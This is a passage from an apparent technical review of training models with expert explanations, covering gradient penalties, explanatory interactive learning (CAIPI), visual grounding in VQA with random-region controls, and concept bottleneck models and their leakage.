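A constraint shrinks the set of candidate models, but it may exclude the best one. Shrinking the set reduces variance, the error that comes from having too few labels to choose well among the candidates. Excluding the best model adds bias, the error that remains however many labels there are. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two into a measure of how good an explanation is:

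$$\underbrace{R_n(\mathcal H) - R_n(\mathcal H_\tau)}_{\text{reduction in variance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(\mathrm{err}(h^*_\tau) - \mathrm{err}(h^*)\big)}_{\text{added bias}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the full set of models and $h^*$ is the best of them, while $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ and $h^*_\tau$ are their equivalents under the constraint. The measure assumes an unlimited supply of explained cases.

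Suppose the expert in the linear example is slightly wrong, so that the best permitted model makes errors on 2% more cases than the best model overall. With $B = 1$ and the upper limits for $R_n$, the reduction in variance is $0.773/\sqrt n$. With 100 labels, this is 0.077, well above the added bias of 0.02. With 10,000 labels, it is only 0.008, so the explanation does more harm than good. The reduction in variance equals the added bias at about 1,500 labels. A slightly wrong explanation can therefore help at the start of a project and do harm later, because the added bias stays the same while the reduction in variance shrinks as labels are added.

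### Alternating between a teacher and a student

Penalising input gradients is slow because the program has to differentiate the network twice, first to get the gradient and again to work out how each weight affects it. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, this took 2.5 times as long as the calculation for the ordinary loss. Their alternative divides the work between two models and makes use of unlabelled cases:

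1. Train a teacher to copy the current model's outputs on the unlabelled cases, with a penalty if its average violation on the explained cases is above $\tau$.
2. Train a student on the labelled cases, and to match the teacher's outputs on the unlabelled ones.
3. Use the student as the current model and repeat.

Only the teacher needs the expensive calculation, and it can be a somewhat smaller network than the student without much loss of accuracy.

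Pukdee and colleagues tried this on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews with deliberately rough explanations. Domain experts had written simple rules for labelling the texts, such as treating "delicious" in a Yelp review as a sign of approval. The explanations were approximate gradients of one such rule. With 150 explained texts and 500 unlabelled ones, the alternating method was more accurate than training on labels alone or adding the penalty directly to the loss, for most of the label counts they tried. It also usually beat self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled cases, so the unlabelled texts alone don't account for the improvement.

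In tests on artificial data, the method also held up better than the direct penalty when the researchers added a lot of noise to the explanations. Its advantage was largest when labels were scarce, as the theory predicts. But the advantage shrank as the number of features grew, even though the bound for linear models implies larger savings in higher dimensions. These tests used neural networks and only 20 explained cases, which may have been too few to convey the shape of a complicated gradient.

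### Flat at the training points, steep in between

A network can have a zero gradient for a forbidden feature at every training case and still respond to larger changes in that feature. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a two-feature dataset in which the network was supposed to ignore the second feature. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary ran in the right direction near each training point but curved between the points.

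Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, because a very smooth function can't change much between nearby points. But it also smooths the network's response to every feature, including those the network needs. Heo and colleagues prove a related result for a simpler kind of model: zero gradients at the training points ensure insensitivity elsewhere only if the whole function is very smooth. This may be one reason why, in Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiments, penalties on attributions changed the explanations much more than the answers.

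Heo and colleagues' alternative is to alter the forbidden features during training and require the network to give the correct answer anyway. This tests larger changes directly, but it works poorly when many features are forbidden. Suppose 90 forbidden features each equal the correct answer, and the one permitted feature equals the answer plus noise with a variance of 0.1. A linear model trained with random changes to the forbidden features gives the permitted one a weight of only 0.1. The rest of the weight is spread over the 90 forbidden features, so the random changes mostly cancel out. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining altered inputs with the gradient penalty.

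*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a neighbourhood around each training case, varying the forbidden features and penalising the largest resulting gradient. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so one version calculates an upper limit instead. The table gives average accuracy across groups of test cases, then accuracy on the worst group. In the skin-lesion images, coloured patches appear beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the cancers.

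| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 64% / 22% | 82% / 52% | 71% / 53% |
| Original gradient penalty | 92% / 85% | 73% / 63% | 75% / 65% |
| Penalty plus altered inputs | 93% / 88% | 83% / 71% | 76% / 76% |
| Penalty over a neighbourhood | 97% / 95% | 85% / 72% | 83% / 82% |

The original penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of skin images but lowered average accuracy by nine percentage points. Ghitu and colleagues found that it had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. Their method avoided this. The version in the table has only been shown to work on fairly small networks, and they used approximations that need less computation for larger ones.

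They also damaged the masks to see which errors mattered. Enlarging the masks did the most harm because they then covered relevant features too, while shrinking them made little difference. An expert who is unsure where a confound ends should therefore draw the mask too small. But masks must cover all the important confounds, because a network that can no longer use one may rely more on another. Their method still worked when only a fifth of the training examples had masks, so they advise improving the quality of masks before increasing the quantity.

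Some confounds are hard to mask. An expert can outline a bandage, but a difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners affects every pixel, including those of the lesion. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are difficult to specify when individual inputs, such as single pixels or the numbers that represent a word inside a language model, mean little to people.

### Training on the features that matter

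Tao and Shokri argue that experts should mark what matters, since it is easier to give the right reason than to list every possible wrong one. Their method avoids the question of how large a relevant gradient should be by comparing the network's internal features instead. It uses an image network in two parts, a feature extractor that turns pixels into internal features and a classifier that turns those features into an answer. Between them, Tao and Shokri insert an extra layer, and each training step has two stages:

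1. Train the whole network on the labels as usual.
2. Run the feature extractor on a copy of the image that shows only the marked region. Then adjust the extra layer so that the features it produces from the full image resemble those from the copy.

The second stage changes only the extra layer, which learns to filter out the rest of the image. Tao and Shokri separated the stages because training on both losses at once can pull the same weights in opposite directions.

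They tested the method on simple drawings and on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Task | Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat (drawings) | 50 | 59% | 61% | 75% |
| Fox or cat (drawings) | 1,000 | 84% | 82% | 90% |
| Triangle up or down | 10 | 60% | 58% | 73% |
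| Triangle up or down | 100 | 69% | 64% | 87% |
| Bird species | 60 | 68% | 75% | 86% |

Networks trained with the marks also agreed with each other much more often. On the fox and cat drawings with 50 training images, two such networks gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 56% for networks trained on labels alone. When Tao and Shokri added coloured squares to the bird photographs as a confound, networks trained with the marks were 88% accurate on clean photographs, compared with 70% for labels alone and 73% for the gradient penalty.

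Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Tao and Shokri tried several learning rates for their own method and kept the best combination, but report a single, higher rate for training on labels alone. The networks and images were also small. The constraint is still soft, because the first stage lets the network use anything that predicts the labels. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they can't force the network to use only the right reasons.

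*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes a similar approach to text, training a small language model to match external importance scores for each word. It measures how much the model relies on each word with integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. A word can therefore get a high score even if the slope is nearly flat at the end of the path. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses no human marks. It trains image models to rely on the same evidence after geometric changes to an image, which makes their reasons more consistent but can't show whether an expert would accept them.

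Marking important regions also costs money. Tao and Shokri put the price at 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box on it, so a labelled and marked image costs four times as much as a labelled one. They conclude that marks are the better investment, but their results support this only for small datasets. On the fox and cat drawings, 50 marked images cost \$2.40 and gave 75% accuracy. Matching that with labels alone took 500 images and cost \$6.00. At higher accuracy, labels alone were cheaper. Labelling and marking 500 images cost \$24 and gave 87%, while labelling 1,500 cost \$18 and gave 88%.

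## Explanatory interactive learning: correcting what an image classifier looks at

An expert who draws masks before training has to guess which features the network will misuse. In explanatory interactive learning, the expert waits until the model has made a prediction and shown its reasons, usually as a heatmap over the image, and then corrects whatever is wrong. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed this approach and a program for it called CAIPI. (The name is short for caipirinha, because the program explains its predictions with LIME.)

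### The CAIPI loop

CAIPI builds on active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that a person should label next. It starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeats four steps:

1. *Choose a case.* The program picks a case from the pool, usually one where the current model is uncertain.
2. *Predict and explain.* It displays the model's prediction and the parts of the case that contributed most to it.
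3. *Collect a correction.* If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the user marks them. If both are right, the user does nothing.
4. *Retrain.* The program turns the marks into extra training cases, called counterexamples, and fits the model again.

Možina's questioning procedure missed correct predictions made for unacceptable reasons, because experts explained only the model's mistakes. A CAIPI user can catch such a prediction if the program selects that case. It may not, because active learning favours uncertain cases and a model that relies on a strong confound will often be confident.

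A counterexample is a copy of the case that keeps the label but replaces one part the user marked as irrelevant. The program can fill that part with random values, an alternative value, or the same part of another training case from the same class, though the last option would not help against a confound that the whole class shares. The program makes $c$ copies for each marked part, so a user who marks three regions adds 15 images when $c$ is 5.

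The recruiter example from the opening section shows why this works. Suppose the model accepts an applicant with a doctorate and a long publication list, and the recruiter marks the publications as irrelevant. The counterexample is an invented applicant with a doctorate, a short list and the label "accept". Adding this applicant to the original six gives a squared error of

$$3(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + (w_1-1)^2,$$

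which is zero only at $(1, 0)$, the doctorate rule. One invented applicant has the same effect as the penalty on $w_2$.

Now the recruiter rejects a real applicant with a doctorate and a short list, which contradicts the invented applicant's label. With one counterexample, the weights become (0.5, 0.5) and the model correctly rejects the real applicant, but with three, the weights become (0.75, 0.25) and the model wrongly accepts. The number of counterexamples therefore works like the penalty strength $\lambda$, and the developer has to choose it just as carefully.

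### Changing the data or changing the loss

Counterexamples work with any model, even those without gradients, such as decision trees. They also change the irrelevant part by a large amount, so a network can't fit them just by having a flat slope at each training point. However, they enlarge the training set, and Heo and colleagues' results suggest that random changes work poorly when many features are forbidden. A gradient penalty needs no extra images, but it requires a differentiable model and a slower calculation.

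Teso and Kersting compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty on a version of Decoy MNIST that has clothing instead of digits and the same kind of misleading grey squares. A network trained on labels alone classified 48% of the test images correctly. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to about 85%, the same as the gradient penalty.

This experiment tested the counterexamples without the interactive loop. A program corrected every training image without error, so the results don't show how many corrections a person would have to make. On the coloured images with two valid rules, counterexamples had little effect on a standard SVM, which could keep using both rules at once, but they clearly steered a version of the SVM that favours rules with few features.

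### Sugar-beet leaves and the agar behind them

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the approach to Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them daily for five days with a hyperspectral camera, which recorded many narrow bands of light, including some in the infrared. This gave 2,410 images, including 1,906 of infected leaves, though only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

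A neural network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected leaves), which was suspiciously high for such a difficult task. The researchers produced heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. For infected leaves, the heatmaps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar around healthy and infected discs reflected light differently.

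A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification. This applied to every image, so the researchers could mask everything outside the leaf without asking for more corrections. They retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They had no test images without the confound, so they made some by filling the background with a uniform average value.

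| Test images | Labels only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The feedback lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the original images, where using the agar helps, and raised it by 6 to 32 points on images with a flat background in place of the agar. The size of the gain is uncertain because the training data had nothing like these backgrounds. The corrected network also did worse on these images than on the originals, which would not happen if it used only the leaf. The heatmaps show it concentrating on the leaf spots, but they are weak evidence that the correction worked because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by inspecting heatmaps.

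With ordinary colour images, no penalty strength made the network ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues found that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images don't record. Penalising a network for relying on irrelevant features is of limited use if the data contain too little relevant information.

Tao and Shokri recommend marking the features that matter, but that would have been difficult here because nobody knows exactly what an early infection should look like in these images. The biologist could, however, confidently say that the agar was irrelevant.

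### Coloured patches in skin-cancer images

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used the skin-lesion images from the previous section, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They trained a network to ignore the patches by penalising their contribution to its output. A program found the patches by searching for areas whose colour differed greatly from typical Caucasian skin, a rule that would need changing for patients with darker skin.

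Their penalty uses contextual decomposition instead of a gradient. A gradient measures how the output would change if the patch changed slightly. Contextual decomposition estimates how much of the present output came from the patch. It splits the output of each layer into a part $\beta$, due to a chosen group of pixels, and a remainder $\gamma$. It carries both parts forward through the network until the final score for a class is

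$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x).$$

The expert sets a target for $\beta$, which is zero for a patch, and the penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and that target. The split needs only a forward pass, so training does not require differentiating the network twice. It also lets developers retrain just the last few layers of an existing network with little computation.

Because $\beta$ can describe a group of pixels, an expert can also let the model use pixels in combination while forbidding it to use them individually. Rieger and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in training, then swapped the colours in the test. They penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31%, which is still poor for reading digits. A gradient penalty, which could not express this constraint, left accuracy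 at 0.2%.

The gains on skin cancer were much smaller. The table gives results on test images without patches and on all test images. F1 combines the share of cancers the network found with the share of its cancer predictions that were correct.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patch images removed | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
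| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Removing the training images with patches gave more than half of the improvement in F1 without any explanation method. Removal is possible when a confound affects only some of the images, but not in the sugar-beet study, where every leaf lay on agar. The gradient penalty did badly, perhaps partly because it needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and could do little tuning. It also lowered average accuracy on these images in Ghitu and colleagues' later tests.

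Felix Friedrich and colleagues compared several methods of explanatory interactive learning in 2023. All the methods improved both accuracy and explanations, but their results varied markedly between benchmarks.

### Training models to look where people look

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and chooses an answer. Many models rely on the wording of the question rather than the photograph. Asked what colour some bananas are, they answer "yellow" even if the bananas in the photograph are green. The VQA-CP dataset tests for this by changing how often each answer occurs between the training and test questions. For example, "tennis" may be the most common answer to "What sport…?" in training, and another sport the most common in the test.

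In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make a model use the photograph by training it on the regions people use. Earlier researchers had shown people a blurred photograph and a question, and recorded which areas they sharpened to answer it. These records covered about 6% of the training data.

The model receives each photograph as a set of regions from an object detector. HINT gives each region two scores, one from the human record and one from the gradient of the correct answer's score. When the two scores rank a pair of regions in opposite orders, HINT adds the difference between the pair's gradient scores to the loss. Suppose people score the bananas 0.8 and the fruit stand 0.3, while the gradient scores are 0.1 and 0.4. The loss for that pair is 0.3, and it disappears once the model ranks the bananas higher. HINT therefore requires no target size for a relevant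 region's gradient.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by seven percentage points, to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention did not reduce its reliance on wording, because later layers could still ignore the regions that received attention. Self-critical reasoning, a method by Jialin Wu and Raymond Mooney, reached 49.5%. It penalises a model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

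### The random-region control

Both methods seemed to show that models answer better when they use the same evidence as people. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this by replacing the human importance scores with useless ones. One version reversed the scores, so that training favoured the regions people had ignored. Two others used random scores, one keeping them fixed throughout training and the other redrawing them on every pass through the data.

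| Guidance | HINT, VQA-CP test | Self-critical reasoning, VQA-CP test | HINT, VQA-CP training | HINT, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 59.4% |

On the VQA-CP test, useless guidance worked as well as human guidance. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant, and any two versions were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions.

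The training accuracy suggests that each penalty worked by making it harder for the model to fit the training data, including the link between a question's wording and its most common answer. This helps on VQA-CP because that link no longer holds in the test. Nearly all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. "No" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a model that answered "no" less often scored better without making any more use of the photograph. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41% to 65%, but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on questions that needed neither yes/no nor a number.

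Shrestha and colleagues then trained without the regions, adding a loss that pushes the score of every answer, correct or not, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on the test, about as well as either method did with human guidance.

An explanation penalty can affect a model through the information in the expert's marks or through the disruption that any additional loss causes. Comparing the model with one trained normally measures both effects together, while training with random marks measures only the disruption. In this case, the disruption accounted for the whole gain in test accuracy. Training on the human scores did make models more likely than the other versions to use a relevant region when they answered correctly, but they did so in only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with self-critical reasoning.

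The control tested two methods on a benchmark where anything that weakens the model's habits raises the score, so it does not show that supervising visual importance can never help. Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting training accuracy, because a model that had really learned to use the photograph should not have to get worse on one set of questions to improve on another.

### When supervision of visual importance helps

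Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, designed a method that passes this test. It combines changes to the data with changes to the loss:

- If the model sees only the important regions, it should still give the right answer.
- If it sees only the unimportant regions, it should give every answer the same probability.
- Its gradients for unimportant regions should be close to zero.
- Its gradients should resemble the importance scores overall.

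The table shows accuracy on test questions whose answers had different frequencies from those in training.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| Self-critical reasoning's loss | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random importance scores | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

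With random scores, VisFIS did worse than training on labels alone, so its gains depend on the content of the marks. VisFIS also improved accuracy by one to three points on questions with the same answer frequencies as the training data, where HINT had lowered it in Shrestha and colleagues' tests. Only the VQA-HAT scores record what people looked at, and the improvement was smallest on that dataset. For the other two datasets, programs derived the important objects from descriptions of the scene. The results are therefore stronger evidence for training on accurate marks than for training on human ones.

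Ying and colleagues also compared millions of individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI. When an explanation was faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the explanation closely matched the important regions, and about 12.5% of the time if it matched them least. When an explanation was unfaithful, how well it matched those regions had almost no connection with accuracy. A more accurate model can also have explanations that match the important regions less well. VisFIS had the highest accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, but the rank correlation between its explanations and the important regions was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the model trained on labels alone.

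This makes it hard to judge a model by its reasons. Ying and colleagues measured how well each model met their requirements on familiar questions, then tried to predict its accuracy on questions with changed answer frequencies. Each model's ordinary test accuracy already predicted this well, with a correlation of 0.86, and adding the measures of its reasons did not improve the prediction.

Another explanation for the weak results is that the relevant object was often missing from the model's input. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that an object detector correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions in GQA. For the rest, a training method might direct the model to a region containing a cow that the detector had labelled as something else. Researchers had also matched regions to relevant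 objects by location alone, and more than half of the regions matched this way contained the wrong thing.

Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training inputs and matched regions by content as well as location. They then tested the models on questions whose answer frequencies differed from those in training and for which the detector had found everything relevant. VisFIS's advantage over training on labels alone grew from 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. HINT went from lowering accuracy by 1.1 points to raising it by 1.6, and a method that supervises attention went from lowering it by 0.7 to raising it by 3.6. Because the repair requires a full description of every training photograph, it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than as a practical method. The results suggest that some of the earlier failures came from teaching models to rely on regions that did not contain the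 answer.

### Accuracy, fairness and heatmaps in gender classification

Image classifiers often use a person's surroundings to guess their gender. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested whether corrections could prevent this. The dataset had 1,830 photographs, each showing one person, whom the first author had labelled as male or female by appearance. In each round, a simulated user marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant in five photographs. CAIPI altered the background in copies of those photographs, the gradient penalty discouraged the network from using the background, and a hybrid did both.

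The heatmap overlap in the table is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the heatmap and the person, divided by the sum of their areas. The next column gives the share of the heatmap's total intensity that falls on the background.

| Training | Accuracy | Heatmap overlap | Heatmap on background | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.6% | 0.32 | 74% | 53.8% |
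| CAIPI, uncertain cases, 1 copy | 75.4% | 0.34 | 70% | 52.8% |
| CAIPI, uncertain cases, 5 copies | 71.2% | 0.23 | 82% | 48.7% |
| CAIPI, confident cases, 5 copies | 66.1% | 0.50 | 58% | 52.0% |
| Gradient penalty, confident cases | 71.1% | 0.33 | 67% | 52.6% |
| Hybrid, confident cases, 1 copy | 73.3% | 0.49 | 51% | 52.9% |

The version of CAIPI with the best heatmap overlap was more than eight points less accurate than training on labels alone. The version with the most evenly divided errors had the worst heatmaps, with more of their intensity on the background than before any correction. Satriani and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, and the highest accuracy in the study amounts to only about two more correct photographs than the baseline, out of 257 in the test set.

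They interpret a more even division of errors as a sign of greater fairness, but the division can become more even while errors increase for both women and men. Judging by the figures for CAIPI with confident cases and five copies, the number of misclassified women rose from about 14 to 18 per 100 test photographs, and the number of misclassified men from about 12 to 16. The outlines also include clothing, so a network could satisfy the correction and still rely on stereotypes about dress.

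Corrections to confident predictions usually improved the heatmaps more than corrections to uncertain ones. This contradicts the usual advice in active learning and supports the concern about how CAIPI selects cases. Inspecting the model's most confident predictions may be a better way to find confounds.

Fairness may also require a model to use a sensitive feature more. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly classed 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network changed these figures only to 44% and 23%. A penalty that encouraged the network to use race and its interactions with other features lowered them to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

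### Masks that are costly or imprecise

Few projects can pay experts to outline thousands of images, so researchers look for cheaper ways to make masks, such as the biologist's single judgement about agar and the colour rule for skin patches. Another is to use a general segmentation model such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without any information about the classifier's task. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shows that SAM can outline the surroundings instead of the dog that the classifier should recognise, or break an object into fragments.

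They compared several targets for a classifier's heatmaps on eight sets of photographs, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. One target was simply the brightness of each pixel, and another came from ALIGN, their own method. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Target for the heatmap | Average accuracy | Sets where accuracy beat no target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | – |
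| SAM's outlines | 82.1% | 2 of 8 |
| Pixel brightness | 82.4% | 4 of 8 |
| ALIGN's learned masks | 84.2% | 6 of 8 |

Hong and colleagues write that SAM's outlines and pixel brightness both improved performance, but average accuracy fell slightly with each. Brightness is a nearly meaningless target, so it unintentionally served as a control like Shrestha and colleagues', and SAM's outlines did no better than it did.

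ALIGN trains a second, smaller network to draw the masks. This network is trained to find a region that the classifier can recognise the object from when everything else is hidden, and can't recognise it without. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the two networks, with the classifier learning to match its heatmaps to the latest masks. When Hong and colleagues trained on one set of everyday photographs and tested on another, ALIGN beat the version without masks in 9 of 12 pairings, but was 17 points worse in one of the others.

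The method requires no annotation time, but it also uses no expert knowledge. The masks mark whatever helps the classifier predict the label. If every infected leaf lay on distinctive agar, the mask network could learn to outline the agar, and training would then strengthen the classifier's reliance on it.

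## Concept bottlenecks: deciding through the expert's own vocabulary

When a cardiologist explains a diagnosis by an "irregular heart rhythm", the data have no column for that property. They are thousands of voltage readings from a heart trace, and no single reading is irregular. A mask could show where the irregularity is, but not what it is. Dix and colleagues distinguish this case from an observation a doctor makes while examining the patient, such as a grey pallor. A developer can add a column for the pallor because it is new information, whereas the rhythm is already in the trace and the model has to learn to detect it.

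A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor scores the expert's concepts from the raw input, and a verdict predictor uses only those scores. The idea is older, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for converting an ordinary neural network: resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. Experts label the concepts in the training cases but not in new ones. They choose the concepts without saying how to combine them, which the verdict predictor learns from the labels. (A user-written decision tree would supply the combination too.)

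### Three ways to train the two parts

Let $g$ be the concept predictor and $f$ the verdict predictor. Case $i$ has input $x_i$, concept labels $c_i$ and verdict $y_i$. The losses for concepts and verdicts are $L_C$ and $L_Y$.

- *Independent training* fits each part to the true labels, minimising $\sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i)$ over $g$ and $\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$ over $f$.
- *Sequential training* fits $g$ in the same way, then minimises $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$ over $f$.
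- *Joint training* fits both at once, minimising $\sum_i \left[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\right]$.

In independent training, the verdict predictor is trained on correct concept values, but in use it receives predicted values that contain errors. Sequential training lets it adapt to those errors. Joint training also adjusts the concept scores to improve the verdict predictions. When $\lambda$ is zero, joint training produces an ordinary network, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it approaches sequential training.

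The bottleneck lets the input affect the verdict only through the scores. Training encourages those scores to match the expert's concepts but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Correcting a concept

One of Koh and colleagues' tasks was to grade arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verdict predictor computes

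$$\text{severity} = 0.7 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.6 \times \text{bone spurs}.$$

For one X-ray, the concept predictor scores narrowing as 1 and bone spurs as 2, so the severity is 1.9, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the bone-spur score to 0. The severity falls to 0.7, which rounds to grade 1, without any retraining.

The other task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on the four-level arthritis scale and the share of birds misidentified.

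| Model | Arthritis error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted, with concepts as extra outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, and the sequential version needed about a quarter of the training data to match the unrestricted network. The X-rays were a favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the bottleneck added 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points of error.

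Koh and colleagues' analysis of linear models suggests when a bottleneck should save data. Suppose there are $k$ concepts and $d$ input features, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the verdicts. With many training cases, the independent bottleneck's avoidable error, as a fraction of the unrestricted model's, is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

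With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and $r = 0.1$, this is one-tenth. The advantage disappears if the concept labels are much noisier than the verdicts.

To simulate corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck did best once all ten were correct, because its verdict predictor had been trained on true concepts. Corrections also helped on the bird task, though several were needed to make a large difference. A real expert would sometimes correct a concept wrongly, so these results overestimate the gains in practice.

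Bottlenecks can also reduce reliance on a confound. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, with each species on one kind of scene in training and a different kind in the test. The unrestricted network misidentified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, such as black wings, so the concept predictor was trained on examples of it against many backgrounds.

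But in one joint model with a low $\lambda$, replacing every predicted concept with its true value made the arthritis grades slightly worse. The verdict predictor had learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts.

### How concept scores leak

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is grade, meaning how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts.

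Joint training can cause leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the verdict that the concepts themselves do not. Suppose every tumour in the data is high-grade and half have spread. If the images contain any clue to the spread, joint training could push the "high grade" score to 0.8 for tumours that have not spread and 0.95 for those that have. Concept accuracy is perfect because every score is above 0.5, but the verdict predictor can choose the treatment by checking whether the score exceeds 0.9. A clinician would wrongly conclude that the recommendation rested on the grade. If the clinician then confirmed that a tumour is high-grade by raising its score from 0.8 to 1, the treatment would change for no medical reason.

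Leakage can occur even if the concept predictor never trains on the verdicts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image, and a predictor given those true values could only guess. The verdict predictor was still right 69% of the time. A score for "is a 4" reflects how much a digit resembles a 4, and this resemblance helps separate odd from even.

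Joint training can let a model use information about a concept that is entirely missing from its vocabulary. In another of their tests, the verdict depended on whether at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two. Predicting the verdict from the true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained model reached 0.999.

### Detecting leakage

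One test for leakage is to replace a model's predicted concepts with the true ones and see whether its verdicts get worse. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both classified every concept and every verdict correctly on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Given the true concepts, one did as well as a verdict predictor trained on them, and the other fell 67 percentage points short of that predictor. Such a drop proves leakage, but good performance with the true concepts does not rule it out.

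They also measure leakage directly. Let $I$ be mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and let $H(y)$ be the entropy of the verdict. For a concept with true value $c_i$ and predicted score $\hat c_i$, the leakage is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

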